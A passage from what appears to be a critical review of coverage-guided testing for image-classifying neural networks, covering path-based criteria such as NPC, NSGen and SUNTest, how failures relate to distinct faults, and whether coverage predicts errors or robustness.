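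| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.8, 1.8, 3.8 | tie | {A} or {C} |
| (0.1, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1, 0.1, 5.1 | class 3 | {C} |

If the true label is still class 1, the last row is a failure.

A list of targets lets a tester search systematically. With one path per class, a ten-class network has 90 combinations of a starting class and a different target class, and the tester can try them all. Random fuzzing might produce hundreds of cat images misclassified as dogs but no ship image misclassified as a frog.

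Liu and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results, with more defects, more test cases and better efficiency. They also claim to be the first to test all of a model's decision logic. Their abstract includes no figures to support either claim. The second claim also depends on the list of paths being complete, which is doubtful because Xie and colleagues needed several abstract paths per class.

The easy seeds, those closest to another class's path, probably already resemble that class, such as the fours that look like nines in the NPC experiments. Starting from them saves time but could concentrate the tests on images that people would also find ambiguous.

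### NSGen: paths written in words

NSGen, introduced by Huang, Sun and colleagues in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (2024), moves away from a path instead of towards one. It keeps a mutant when the mutant's decision path differs enough from its seed's, and it compares the two paths as English sentences.

To describe a neuron, NSGen collects the 15 images that activate it most and highlights the regions responsible. A captioning model, trained on human descriptions of 20,000 neurons, then writes a short phrase such as "beak". The procedure favours phrases that fit this neuron better than neurons in general, to avoid giving every neuron the same vague description.

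For each seed and mutant, NSGen calculates how much each neuron contributed to the prediction and picks the top neuron in each of five or ten layers, depending on the network. It puts the descriptions of these neurons into the template "a photo of [predicted class] with [descriptions]", which gives one sentence for the seed and one for the mutant. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, converts the two sentences into lists of numbers, and NSGen measures how similar the lists are. On CIFAR-10, it keeps the mutant if the similarity is below 0.81, the lower quartile of similarities in a trial run.

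One example starts with a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird. The labels along its original path are "stick", "eye", "beak", and "head and stripes". Blurring the photograph changes them to "stick", "tail, stripes", "ear, stripes", and "black-and-white stripes", and the network classifies the image as an indri, a black-and-white lemur. A developer can learn more from these labels than from a list of neuron numbers.

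Huang and colleagues compared NSGen with 12 coverage criteria on three networks and four image collections. Each run began with 1,000 seeds and stopped after 10,000 iterations or six hours. These are some of the results for ResNet50, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10:

| Guide | Mutants kept | Misclassified | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 1,897 | 1,252 | 66% |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 9,889 | 5,157 | 52% |
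| Neural coverage (NLC) | 10,000 | 5,010 | 50% |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 888 | 877 | 99% |
| NSGen | 10,000 | 8,075 | 81% |

Across all the networks and datasets, NSGen produced 21.4% to 61.2% more misclassified mutants than NLC, which the researchers treat as the best earlier criterion.

The ablation test raises doubts about how much of this gain comes from paths. One variant drops the language and compares the selected neurons directly, using Jaccard similarity. Another keeps the language but describes every neuron in the chosen layers instead of only the most important ones. The table gives the number of misclassified mutants and, for the last variant, the number kept (in brackets).

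| Data and network | NLC | Selected neurons, no language | All neurons, with language | Full NSGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 6,651 | 6,925 | 948 (955) | 9,815 |
| Oxford flowers, MobileNet | 6,031 | 5,920 | 4,701 (5,277) | 8,695 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 5,344 | 4,923 | 0 (0) | 8,393 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 7,505 | 7,345 | 1,000 (1,008) | 9,653 |

Comparing the critical neurons directly did about as well as NLC, so nearly all of NSGen's advantage appears when it converts the paths into sentences. But those sentences include the predicted class. If a mutation changes the prediction from "bulbul" to "indri", the sentence changes even if the critical neurons stay the same. NSGen may therefore be selecting failures partly because the predicted class has changed.

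The all-neurons variant is close to a test of this explanation. Each neuron's description is fixed, so listing all of them should give the same list for the seed and the mutant, and the two sentences can then differ only in the predicted class. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, 99% of the mutants this variant kept were failures. It kept far fewer mutants than full NSGen, so the neuron descriptions do contribute, perhaps by pushing more sentences below the similarity limit. Removing the class name from the template would show how much they contribute, but Huang and colleagues tried only templates with one to four class names.

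### Starting from the neurons that accompany failures

Another approach looks for the parts of the network that are active when it goes wrong. It adapts spectrum-based fault localization, a debugging technique that ranks lines of code by how often failing tests run them compared with passing tests. For a neuron, one common formula, Tarantula, is

$$\text{suspiciousness} = \frac{a_f / F}{a_f / F + a_p / P}$$

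where *F* and *P* are the numbers of misclassified and correctly classified inputs, and $a_f$ and $a_p$ are how many of each activate the neuron. If a neuron is active on 30 of 40 failures and on 90 of 360 correct answers, its score is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75. A neuron that is equally common in both groups scores 0.5.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) applies this idea to paths. Its method, NP-SBFL, finds critical neurons by relevance propagation and uses a suspiciousness formula to classify some of them as faulty. It then creates inputs that activate the path these neurons form. Activating them all at once is difficult because a change that raises one neuron's activation can lower another's. NP-SBFL therefore uses multi-stage gradient ascent, which activates the neurons one at a time while keeping the earlier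 ones active.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, NP-SBFL had an average fault detection rate of 96.75% with the Tarantula formula. DeepFault, an earlier method that looks for suspicious neurons instead of paths, reached 89.90% with the Ochiai formula. The rate is probably the share of synthesized inputs that expose a failure when they activate the suspicious path. It can't be the share of a trained network's defects that the method found, since nobody has a complete list of them.

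The rate also depends heavily on how the inputs are made. With ordinary gradient ascent and Ochiai, NP-SBFL reached 60.61%, well below DeepFault. Looking for paths was therefore not enough by itself to beat a method based on single neurons, and a good part of the improvement probably came from the better way of activating the paths.

*White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes SUNTest, a fuzzing loop that uses suspicious neurons. (Guo and Tao also wrote the survey of coverage criteria.) SUNTest works on the last hidden layer and gives each neuron its own activation threshold. To set the threshold, it divides the range of the neuron's outputs on the training data into 1,000 intervals and averages the 100 that contain the most outputs. It then uses the 10% of neurons with the highest suspiciousness scores to guide the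 mutations.

When a mutant doesn't change the answer, SUNTest decides whether to continue from it using a fitness score:

$$F(x) = f(x) + g(x)$$

Here *f* is the combined output of a random 80% of the suspicious neurons, and *g* is the distance from *x* to the closest failure already found, based on neuron outputs. The first term pushes the search towards errors, and the second discourages repeats. (Taken literally, the formula for *g* adds up each input's neuron outputs before comparing them. Two inputs that activate entirely different neurons could then have a distance of zero.)

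SUNTest also learns which of its ten mutations to use. It ranks mutations higher for producing new kinds of error and for raising the fitness score, but it can still select lower-ranked ones. The probability of moving to a mutation three places further down the list is 0.9³, or 73%.

Guo and colleagues ran SUNTest on eight networks with 200 seeds and at most five rounds of mutation per seed, for up to 1,000 mutants. Compared with three other generators, it found on average up to 310.5 more misclassified inputs and 29.2 to 80.9 more fault types. They define a fault type as a pair of true and predicted labels, such as a 3 misread as a 5.

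### Alignment and adversarial attacks

All of these methods resemble adversarial attacks. DeepCNP is closest to a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. For a target class *t*, the two problems can be written as

$$\text{attack:}\quad \min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) \qquad\qquad \text{alignment:}\quad \min_{\delta}\; \sum_{l} d\big(a_l(x+\delta),\, p_l^{\,t}\big)$$

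both with a limit on the size of the change δ. The attack makes the output more like *t*. Alignment makes the activity $a_l$ in each layer more like the target path $p_l^{\,t}$, using some measure of mismatch *d*. (This is a general form of alignment, not DeepCNP's own loss function.)

Sometimes the two are almost the same. For the seed (0.3, 0.8) above, reducing x₁ by 0.1 moves the input to the boundary with class 3. The most direct attack moves it 0.097 in nearly the same direction. The path also changes from {A} to {C} exactly when the answer changes, so tracking the path gives a tester no extra information here.

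The class 2 seed (0, −1), by contrast, can change class without changing its path, {B}. An attack can move it 0.80, to (−0.5, −0.38), where the scores are −5.2, 3.96 and 4.12. The network classifies this input as class 3, but B supplies 3.04 of the winning score and C only 1.08, so the critical path is still {B}. To reach {C}, the usual path for class 3, the seed has to move about 0.96, to somewhere like (−0.3, −0.09).

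Alignment is a stricter requirement than an attack because the input must follow the route that the network normally uses for the target class, whereas an attack can use any route that produces the target answer. Alignment might therefore expose a different kind of weakness, where the network applies its normal logic for a class to an image of something else. It also requires a larger change to the input, as in this example.

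Pei and colleagues had earlier shown with DeepXplore that a generator can produce inputs that differ from ordinary adversarial examples. DeepXplore's inputs had 33.2% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of adversarial inputs. But DeepXplore was built to maximize neuron coverage, so this result is unsurprising. A fairer test for DeepCNP would give a standard targeted attack the same seeds, target classes, time and limit on input changes, then count how many kinds of error each method finds. If the attack found as many, aligning paths would be unnecessary.

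### Whether the true label survives

A misclassified mutant is a failure only if the seed's label is still correct for it. Adding a short bar to the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7. A network that classifies the new image as a 7 is right, but an automatic test that compares the output with the seed's label will record an error.

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that a mutant has the same expected answer as its seed. They limit the mutations to five rounds because more would change the meaning of the image too much. Huang and colleagues allow changes to fewer than 20% of the pixels and change no pixel's value by more than 40% of its range. Lee and colleagues limit the overall distance from the seed, and Pei and colleagues let the tester restrict changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting.

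These limits reduce the risk but don't remove it. On a 28 × 28 digit, a 20% limit would allow changes to 156 pixels, and a bar that turns a 1 into a 7 might need about 20 pixels. The cap on how much each pixel can change would make the bar grey instead of white, so a person may or may not see a 7. A fixed limit is also too strict for some changes, such as moving a digit slightly to the left, which alters many pixels but doesn't change the label.

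Alignment makes the problem worse, at least in principle. If critical paths capture what the network has learned about sevens, an image with a perfect "seven" path should have the features of a seven. The more accurate the paths are, the more likely a fully aligned image is to have become a real member of the target class. A strict limit on changes to the image will probably preserve its original label, but the result is then close to an ordinary adversarial example. DeepCNP would be most useful between these extremes, where the image takes a different path through the network but still shows the same object.

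Measures of image quality don't show whether a mutated image still belongs to its original class. Guo and colleagues use two standard measures of whether images are clear, varied and similar to real photographs, and Hashemifar and colleagues also report how natural their synthesized inputs are. A clear, natural-looking 7 would do well on all of these measures even if it began as a 1, so people have to look at the mutants. Huang and colleagues recruited nine graduate students to rate 100 neuron descriptions (average score 0.86 out of 1). The same panel could also have labelled a few hundred mutants, without seeing the originals, to estimate how many of the reported errors are genuine.

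### Whether many failures mean many defects

Huang and colleagues call every misclassified mutant a fault, but these are failures. Many must be closely related, because the 8,075 failures on CIFAR-10 came from 1,000 seeds and the loop often mutates an image that is already a mutant. Hashemifar and colleagues point out that a misclassification doesn't necessarily indicate a bug, because no network can guarantee perfect accuracy.

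To account for diversity, DeepCNP is designed to cover different paths and target classes, SUNTest counts different fault types, and NSGen counts how many classes the failures cover. This is much better than counting failures alone, because a suite whose images were all misclassified as "frog" would cover only one class, however many failures it contained.

NSGen's results show how weakly the two counts can be related. The table compares it with an older criterion on each ImageNet network.

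| Network | NSGen: failures | NSGen: classes | Older criterion | Its failures | Its classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 9,815 | 751 | Neuron boundary coverage | 6,008 | 750 |
| VGG16 | 9,665 | 702 | *k*-multisection coverage | 7,110 | 699 |
| MobileNet | 8,867 | 776 | Neuron boundary coverage | 5,124 | 767 |

On ResNet50, NSGen produced 3,807 more failures and covered one more class. It did better when every method had to supply exactly 1,000 mutants, with failures covering 409 classes on the same network against 339 for neuron coverage. NSGen therefore seems to reach different classes sooner, and the advantage fades as the suites grow.

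Target classes are an even weaker measure for DeepCNP, because the tester chooses them. A method that tries all 90 pairs of original and target class on a ten-class network will probably find faults for most of them if it can change the images enough, and a targeted attack could do the same. The number of fault types then depends on which pairs the tester tries and how much the images may change, so even a very good network could show all 90.

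A pair of labels also doesn't correspond to a single defect. A network might misread 3s as 5s for two reasons, such as thick strokes and an unusual slant, and both would count as one type. Poor handling of blur could cause dozens of different confusions, which would count as dozens of types. Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the failures, which gets closer to the cause. Huang and colleagues plotted the features of their mutants and found groups that three other criteria had missed, including errors like the bulbul with "indri" stripes. This is better evidence of new defects than the class counts, though the plot covers only one network and they don't report the number of groups.

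A stronger test is to repair the supposed defect and see which failures disappear. Guo and colleagues tried something like this by reversing the weights of the most suspicious 10% of neurons, using a mixture of 80% ordinary test images and 20% adversarial ones. VGG19's error rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 44.26% to 42.67% at best, and VGG16's on CIFAR-10 fell from 32.16% to 32.07%. Reversing the weights of 60% of VGG16's neurons raised its error rate to 95.08%. The suspicious neurons evidently also contribute to many correct answers, so they are not faulty in the way a wrong line of code is.

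## Whether higher coverage reveals more faults

The third premise of the coverage argument is that exercising more of a network's decision logic reveals more faults. Researchers have tested three different claims under this heading:

- The score rises when a tester adds known errors to a suite.
- Of two suites of the same size, the one with the higher score contains more failures.
- The suite with the higher score exposes more distinct faults.

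Even if a criterion's score rises with the number of errors in a suite, the higher-scoring of two suites may not reveal more faults. Suppose that adding errors raises the score by half a point on average, but random suites differ by several points because of the other images in them. A tester who picked the higher-scoring of two suites would often get the one with fewer failures. Even if that suite had more failures, they could all come from one fault.

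### Adding known errors to a suite

Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 benign test images and made six more suites of the same size by replacing 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the images with errors. One version used natural errors, and the other used adversarial examples from PGD (projected gradient descent), an attack that changes an image in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, while keeping the total change within a set limit. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results. Keeping the suite size fixed was a clear improvement on Ma and colleagues' earlier experiment, which doubled the suite when it added adversarial images.

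SNPC and ANPC rose with the share of errors in most cases, and more steadily than the older scores. On adversarial examples for AlexNet, SNPC rose while most scores moved erratically. *k*-multisection coverage rose with natural errors but fell with adversarial ones on three of the five networks. On natural errors for the two VGG16 networks, however, most criteria followed similar curves, and on SADL-2 plain neuron coverage behaved much like SNPC.

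The published curves don't show how far any score rose, because Xie and colleagues divided each change by the criterion's own range:

$$\text{rescaled change}(s) = \frac{\text{Cov}(s) - \text{Cov}(s_0)}{\max(\Delta) - \min(\Delta)}$$

Here *s*₀ is the original suite, *s* is a suite with errors, and Δ is the set of changes across all the suites. The table shows the results for two invented criteria.

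| Share of errors | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion X, coverage | 20.00% | 20.01% | 20.01% | 20.02% | 20.03% | 20.04% | 20.05% |
| Criterion Y, coverage | 20% | 21% | 21% | 22% | 23% | 24% | 25% |
| Rescaled change, X and Y | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Y changed a hundred times as much as X, but they have the same curve. A score completely unrelated to errors would also fill the whole range through random variation alone.

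The actual changes in SNPC can't have been large. With these settings, one image can add at most 0.05 percentage points, so ten errors can add at most 0.5 points and 100 errors at most 5. The rise was probably much smaller, since many errors must have fallen in buckets that the suite already covered. To interpret a difference between the scores of two real suites, a tester would need to know the size of the rise and how much it varied between repeats.

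It is also unclear whether SNPC responds to errors or just to unusual images. Misclassified images are often unusual, such as a smudged digit, and unusual images probably fall into rarely used similarity buckets even when the network classifies them correctly. Xie and colleagues could check this by replacing the same number of images with unusual ones that the network classifies correctly. If the score rose just as much, it would be measuring how unusual the images are.

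### Variety among the answers

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, proposed another property that a good suite should have. They call it output impartiality, and it measures how evenly the network's predictions spread over the classes:

$$\text{impartiality} = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log |C|}$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of predictions that go to class *k* and |*C*| is the number of classes. It is 1 if all classes are equally common and 0 if every prediction is the same. With ten classes, an even split between just two of them gives 0.30. A suite that only makes a network answer "dog" can't expose its other confusions, however many failures it contains.

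Xie and colleagues used Harel-Canada and colleagues' tool to generate 48 suites for SADL-1 and about 170 for each of three other networks. They left out ImageNet because every adversarial example from the tool fell in the same class. They then correlated impartiality with each coverage score.

| Network | SNPC, 100 images | ANPC, 100 | IDC, 100 | SNPC, 500 images | ANPC, 500 | IDC, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
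| SADL-1 | 0.723 | −0.244 | −0.360 | 0.870 | 0.340 | −0.707 |
| SADL-2 | 0.789 | 0.482 | 0.587 | 0.817 | 0.584 | 0.473 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | −0.055 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.821 | 0.141 | 0.210 |
| AlexNet | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.908 | 0.931 |

For test suites of 100 images, Xie and colleagues report average correlations of 0.612 for SNPC, 0.601 for ANPC and 0.298 for importance-driven coverage (IDC). The SNPC and IDC averages match the table, but ANPC's four values average 0.303, which would make it about equal to IDC at this size. At 500 images, the averages are 0.871 for SNPC, 0.493 for ANPC and 0.534 for *k*-multisection coverage, whose average was negative at 100.

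Xie and colleagues looked into the negative cases, ANPC on SADL-1 and SNPC on VGG16. In some of the small suites, most images got the same prediction but took different paths, so coverage was high while impartiality was low.

The SNPC formula can explain much of the improvement in larger suites. Its 10% ceiling for suites with a single predicted class doesn't affect suites of 100 images, which can't exceed 5% anyway. The ceiling matters with 500 images, because a balanced suite of that size could reach 25%. The formula therefore builds in some correlation with impartiality, and a tester who wants balanced predictions can count them without extracting any paths.

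### Do high-scoring suites contain more failures?

NPC's experiment with known errors follows a design that Li and colleagues used in 2019, but Li's team got much less encouraging results. According to Guo and colleagues, Li's team found no significant correlation between coverage and misclassification rates on natural inputs. High-coverage suites had looked effective largely because they contained adversarial inputs. Li's team tested criteria that use neuron outputs, but not SNPC and ANPC, which NPC introduced three years later.

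Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only neuron coverage, at four thresholds. They modified two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, by adding a penalty when a few neurons dominate a layer. This pushes the attacks toward images that both fool the network and activate more neurons. Using different settings on eight networks, they generated 2,095 suites containing over 200,000 images in total, and tested whether coverage correlated with three desirable properties.

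| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation | Results in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection (successful attacks) | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 | 21 | 64 |

Some classes activate more neurons than others to begin with, so pushing coverage up also pushed predictions towards those classes.

Some of Harel-Canada and colleagues' negative results for defect detection may come from how they generated their test suites. An attack that must also spread activity across neurons has less freedom to fool the network, so higher coverage could accompany fewer successful attacks even if the two were unrelated in ordinary suites. Their experiment supports their warning against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation well, and they don't call the measure useless.

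Later studies found clearer differences between the criteria. Guo and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues (2024) compared suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage, which measures distance from the training data, rose with the share of errors, while criteria based on neuron outputs did not. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that some scores correlated with errors, but not consistently across suite sizes, datasets and ways of altering the inputs. Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) compared coverage with mutation testing, which checks whether a suite can distinguish a network from copies with planted defects. Mutation testing was more sensitive to errors than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy.

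*Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists neurons, their values and decision paths among the units that criteria try to cover. Guo and colleagues report that surprise coverage indicated natural errors better than neuron-based criteria did in this study, but they give no separate result for NPC. They also conclude from the work of Wang's and Yan's teams that the earlier criteria struggle to detect errors and measure diversity at the same time. Neuron coverage and *k*-multisection coverage rose as a test suite included more classes, especially when it started with only a few, while surprise coverage barely changed.

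### Do they expose more distinct faults?

Counting faults is harder than counting failures, even in ordinary software. *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures* (2024) describes a failure as something a tester can observe and a fault as a hypothesis about its cause. One failure may have several possible explanations, so two testers could count different numbers of faults from the same test results.

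Aghababaeyan and colleagues made such a hypothesis testable for neural networks. To form the groups of misclassified images that they count as faults, they used 512 features from a separate, pre-trained VGG-16 network, along with each image's true and predicted labels. On their LeNet-5 for MNIST, 1,215 misclassified test images and 8,055 misclassified training images formed just 85 groups. (This was a weak network, with an accuracy of 87.85%.)

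If a group represents one fault, training on some of its images should fix the network's errors on the others. For each of the ten largest groups, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two CIFAR-10 networks with 85% of the group's images and tested them on the remaining 15%.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same group | Accuracy on other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer ConvNet | 66.6% | 27.7% |
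| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

By definition, the original networks misclassified all these images. The gap is good evidence that the groups reflect real differences in what goes wrong. The groups aren't completely separate faults, however, since fixing one group also fixed over a quarter of the images in the others.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used these groups to test coverage directly. They drew 60 random suites of each size from 100 to 1,000 images and correlated the number of faults in a suite with its score on seven coverage criteria. They also calculated geometric diversity, which doesn't use the tested network. It treats each image's features as an arrow and measures the squared volume that the arrows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while the more similar pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) has a diversity of 0.36.

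The table gives rank correlations with the number of faults for suites of 200 images.

| Score | ConvNet (CIFAR-10) | LeNet-5 (MNIST) | LeNet-1 (MNIST) | LeNet-4 (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Neuron coverage | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
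| Top-*k* neuron coverage | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.19 |

Several coverage criteria correlated significantly with faults in some settings, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues' conclusion that coverage does not correlate with faults is a little too strong. On the ConvNet, top-*k* neuron coverage, the share of neurons that are ever among the most active in their layer, had correlations of 0.27 to 0.36 at three suite sizes, but almost exactly zero at 1,000 images. A tester couldn't rely on neuron boundary coverage, because its correlation on LeNet-1 went from −0.30 with suites of 100 to 0.32 with suites of 200.

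Random suites of the same size also tend to have similar scores, and 60 suites are too few to detect a weak relationship reliably. With 60 suites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 to be significant. This experiment may therefore have missed a small real effect for some coverage criteria.

Geometric diversity did better on every network, but a correlation of 0.3 is weak and accounts for about 9% of the variation in the suites' ranking by faults. Geometric diversity also had an advantage, since its score and the fault groups both came from VGG-16 features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem by grouping all the test images, including the correctly classified ones. Suites that covered more of these general groups didn't contain more faults, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects variety among the images.

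None of the seven criteria uses critical paths, and Xie and colleagues did not count distinct faults. Hashemifar and colleagues reported a positive correlation between path coverage and failed tests for NP-SBFL. However, failed tests measure failures rather than distinct faults, and NP-SBFL deliberately creates inputs that activate suspicious paths.

In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between misclassification rates and either coverage or diversity scores. This suggests that even geometric diversity is more useful for finding different faults than for finding many failures.

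### What went wrong with neural coverage

Neural coverage (NLC), from 2023, had strong experimental results, and its developers argued that it met eight requirements that no earlier criterion fully met. In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues found problems with both the NLC score and the experiments, and several of their points apply to NPC.

NLC measures how much neurons' outputs vary across a suite, and how they vary together:

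$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)\right|$$

Here *m*ₗ is the number of neurons in layer *l*, and cov is the covariance of two neurons' outputs (a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance). The score needs no thresholds or buckets, but adding a test can lower it. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

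NLC's developers dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, which makes the final score depend on the order of the tests. In the same example, running the tests with the two smaller outputs first gives a final score of 62.5, and running them last gives 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score for VGG16 on ImageNet was 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the score on every network, although the score was supposed to describe all the layers.

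SNPC avoids these problems and gives every layer the same number of buckets. But Kim and colleagues also recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, as code coverage tools do for each file. SNPC combines all the layers into one number, so a tester can't tell from a low score which part of the network needs more tests.

Kim and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is more serious for NPC. NLC's developers assumed that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than the ordinary test set, and judged coverage criteria by whether they gave that result. Kim and colleagues reject this because coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different. A suite of only strange cases may produce many failures and still leave most normal behaviour untested. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a crash usually covers less code than a large suite that passes.

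NPC's experiment with known errors relies on a similar assumption, since Xie and colleagues expected coverage to rise whenever errors replaced ordinary images. They even suggested that *k*-multisection coverage fell on adversarial examples because replacing ordinary images reduced the variety of the network's main behaviour. If so, the fall was correct for a score that measures main behaviour, and shouldn't count against it. (NPC's experiment did include natural errors, which Kim and colleagues say most work on coverage has neglected.)

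NLC's developers slightly altered 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers, and assumed that these made a weaker suite than the original test set. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption by altering CIFAR-10 test images in the same way and trying both suites on 101 networks with planted defects. The altered images detected 46 of the defects and the originals detected 44, a tiny difference but the opposite of the assumed order.

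They suggest comparing test suites that each contain all the tests in the previous one, because the larger suite can't be weaker. They also recommend testing criteria on real or planted defects, and checking whether a criterion helps a generator find useful inputs. The field still has no comprehensive benchmark of real defects in neural networks, so researchers must rely on planted ones for now.

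### Uncertainty and surprise as competitors

A tester who wants failures doesn't have to use coverage. The network's own probabilities often give a useful hint, and they are much cheaper to compute. DeepGini, for example, scores an image by

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the network gives to class *k*. An even split between two classes scores 0.5, while probabilities of 98% and 2% score 0.04. The tester labels the highest-scoring images first.

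Researchers usually compare such rankings by the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which is higher when errors appear earlier in the list. For five images with two errors, APFD is 0.8 if the errors come first and 0.2 if they come last. In this setting, it usually counts failures rather than distinct faults.

Guo and colleagues describe three comparisons. Ma and colleagues (2021) found that uncertainty correlated moderately to strongly with misclassification, and that retraining on uncertain inputs raised accuracy more than retraining on inputs chosen by coverage. Weiss and colleagues (2022) found that DeepGini did better overall than coverage-based methods, considering its speed, rankings and retraining benefits. But Wang and colleagues found that distance-based surprise coverage ranked natural errors better than both uncertainty and criteria based on neuron outputs.

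The studies may disagree because they used different data and networks, but criteria based on neuron outputs did not perform best in any of the three comparisons. Surprise coverage also did poorly in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment, which counted faults. A method that is good at finding errors early could easily be bad at finding different kinds of error, and vice versa. For instance, ranking inputs by uncertainty might fill the top of the list with a hundred digits that all look halfway between 4 and 9.

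Wang and colleagues used coverage to rank individual images, starting with an empty suite and repeatedly adding the image that raised the score most. SNPC would have trouble ranking images this way. Nearly every image on its own covers the same number of SNPC buckets, so nearly all would tie for first place, whether or not the network classified them correctly. Later choices would depend on how an image differed from those already in the suite, which could help a tester find more varied errors but wouldn't show which images the network was likely to misclassify.

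### NPC's answer to its critics

Xie and colleagues knew about most of these objections and designed NPC to meet them. They argue that the older criteria failed because nobody knew how active neurons related to a network's decisions, which critical paths were meant to show. They also responded fairly by testing NPC against the critics' own standards, using Li and colleagues' design for errors and Harel-Canada and colleagues' tool for impartiality. SNPC did better than the older scores on both.

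The studies by Li's and Harel-Canada's teams predate NPC, Aghababaeyan and colleagues didn't test it, and Kim and colleagues only describe it, so their criticism of other criteria neither refutes nor supports NPC. The favourable results for NPC come from the people who developed it. Guo and colleagues found that only two of the 89 papers they examined tested any criterion's correlation with output impartiality. These were Harel-Canada and colleagues' study of neuron coverage and the NPC paper.

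Wang and colleagues' study is the most relevant independent work on natural errors. In their survey of coverage, Guo and colleagues single out surprise coverage from that study, not path coverage. They would probably have said so if SNPC or ANPC had clearly been the best at finding errors. Independent replications therefore don't yet support the claim that path criteria have overcome the earlier objections, at least for finding faults.

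A researcher could test this directly by scoring the same random suites with SNPC, ANPC and geometric diversity, using more than 60 suites of each size, and checking which measure best predicts the number of faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues have already grouped the faults for six combinations of network and dataset, and SNPC takes at most a couple of minutes per thousand images on the networks that Xie and colleagues timed.

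## Whether coverage is linked to robustness

A test suite could expose many of a network's faults without making the network harder to fool. The fourth premise of the coverage argument, that coverage is linked to robustness, therefore needs separate evidence. Researchers have checked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust, and whether retraining a network on inputs that raise coverage makes it more robust. Others have used an input's path to tell whether the input is adversarial. This method classifies single inputs and doesn't require a coverage score.

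### Measuring robustness by attack and by proof

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, define robustness at one input *x*. A network *f* is robust there, for a limit δ, if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \delta$$

The perturbation set contains all inputs *x*′ within the limit. The value of *p* determines how to measure a change. The limit applies to the largest change in any pixel when *p* = ∞, the straight-line distance between the two inputs when *p* = 2, and the number of pixels changed when *p* = 0.

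This definition only requires the answer to stay the same, so a network that calls every image a frog is perfectly robust. Robust accuracy avoids that problem by requiring the correct label *y* across the whole perturbation set:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x, y) \in X : f(x') = y \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \delta\}|}{|X|}$$

It assumes that δ is too small to change what the image shows. A tester can use attacks to find an upper bound on robust accuracy and proofs to find a lower bound. If attacks fool the network on 40 of 100 images and proofs rule out any successful attack on 35, robust accuracy lies between 35% and 60%.

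The toy network classifies (0.3, 0.8) as class 1, whose score is 1 higher than class 2's and 2 higher than class 3's. If each input number may change by up to 0.07, an attacker can choose (0.37, 0.73). The scores for the three classes become 4.78, 4.83 and 1.03, so the network now classifies the input as class 2. This one input proves that the network isn't robust to changes of up to 0.07.

At a limit of 0.06, every attack fails, and we can show by arithmetic that this is not because the attacker searched badly. Within the limit, A and C stay on and B stays off. Class 1's lead over class 2 is then 5x₂ − 10x₁, which is at least 1 − 15 × 0.06 = 0.1. Its lead over class 3 is 20x₁ − 5x₂, which is at least 2 − 25 × 0.06 = 0.5. Both leads are positive, so the answer cannot change.

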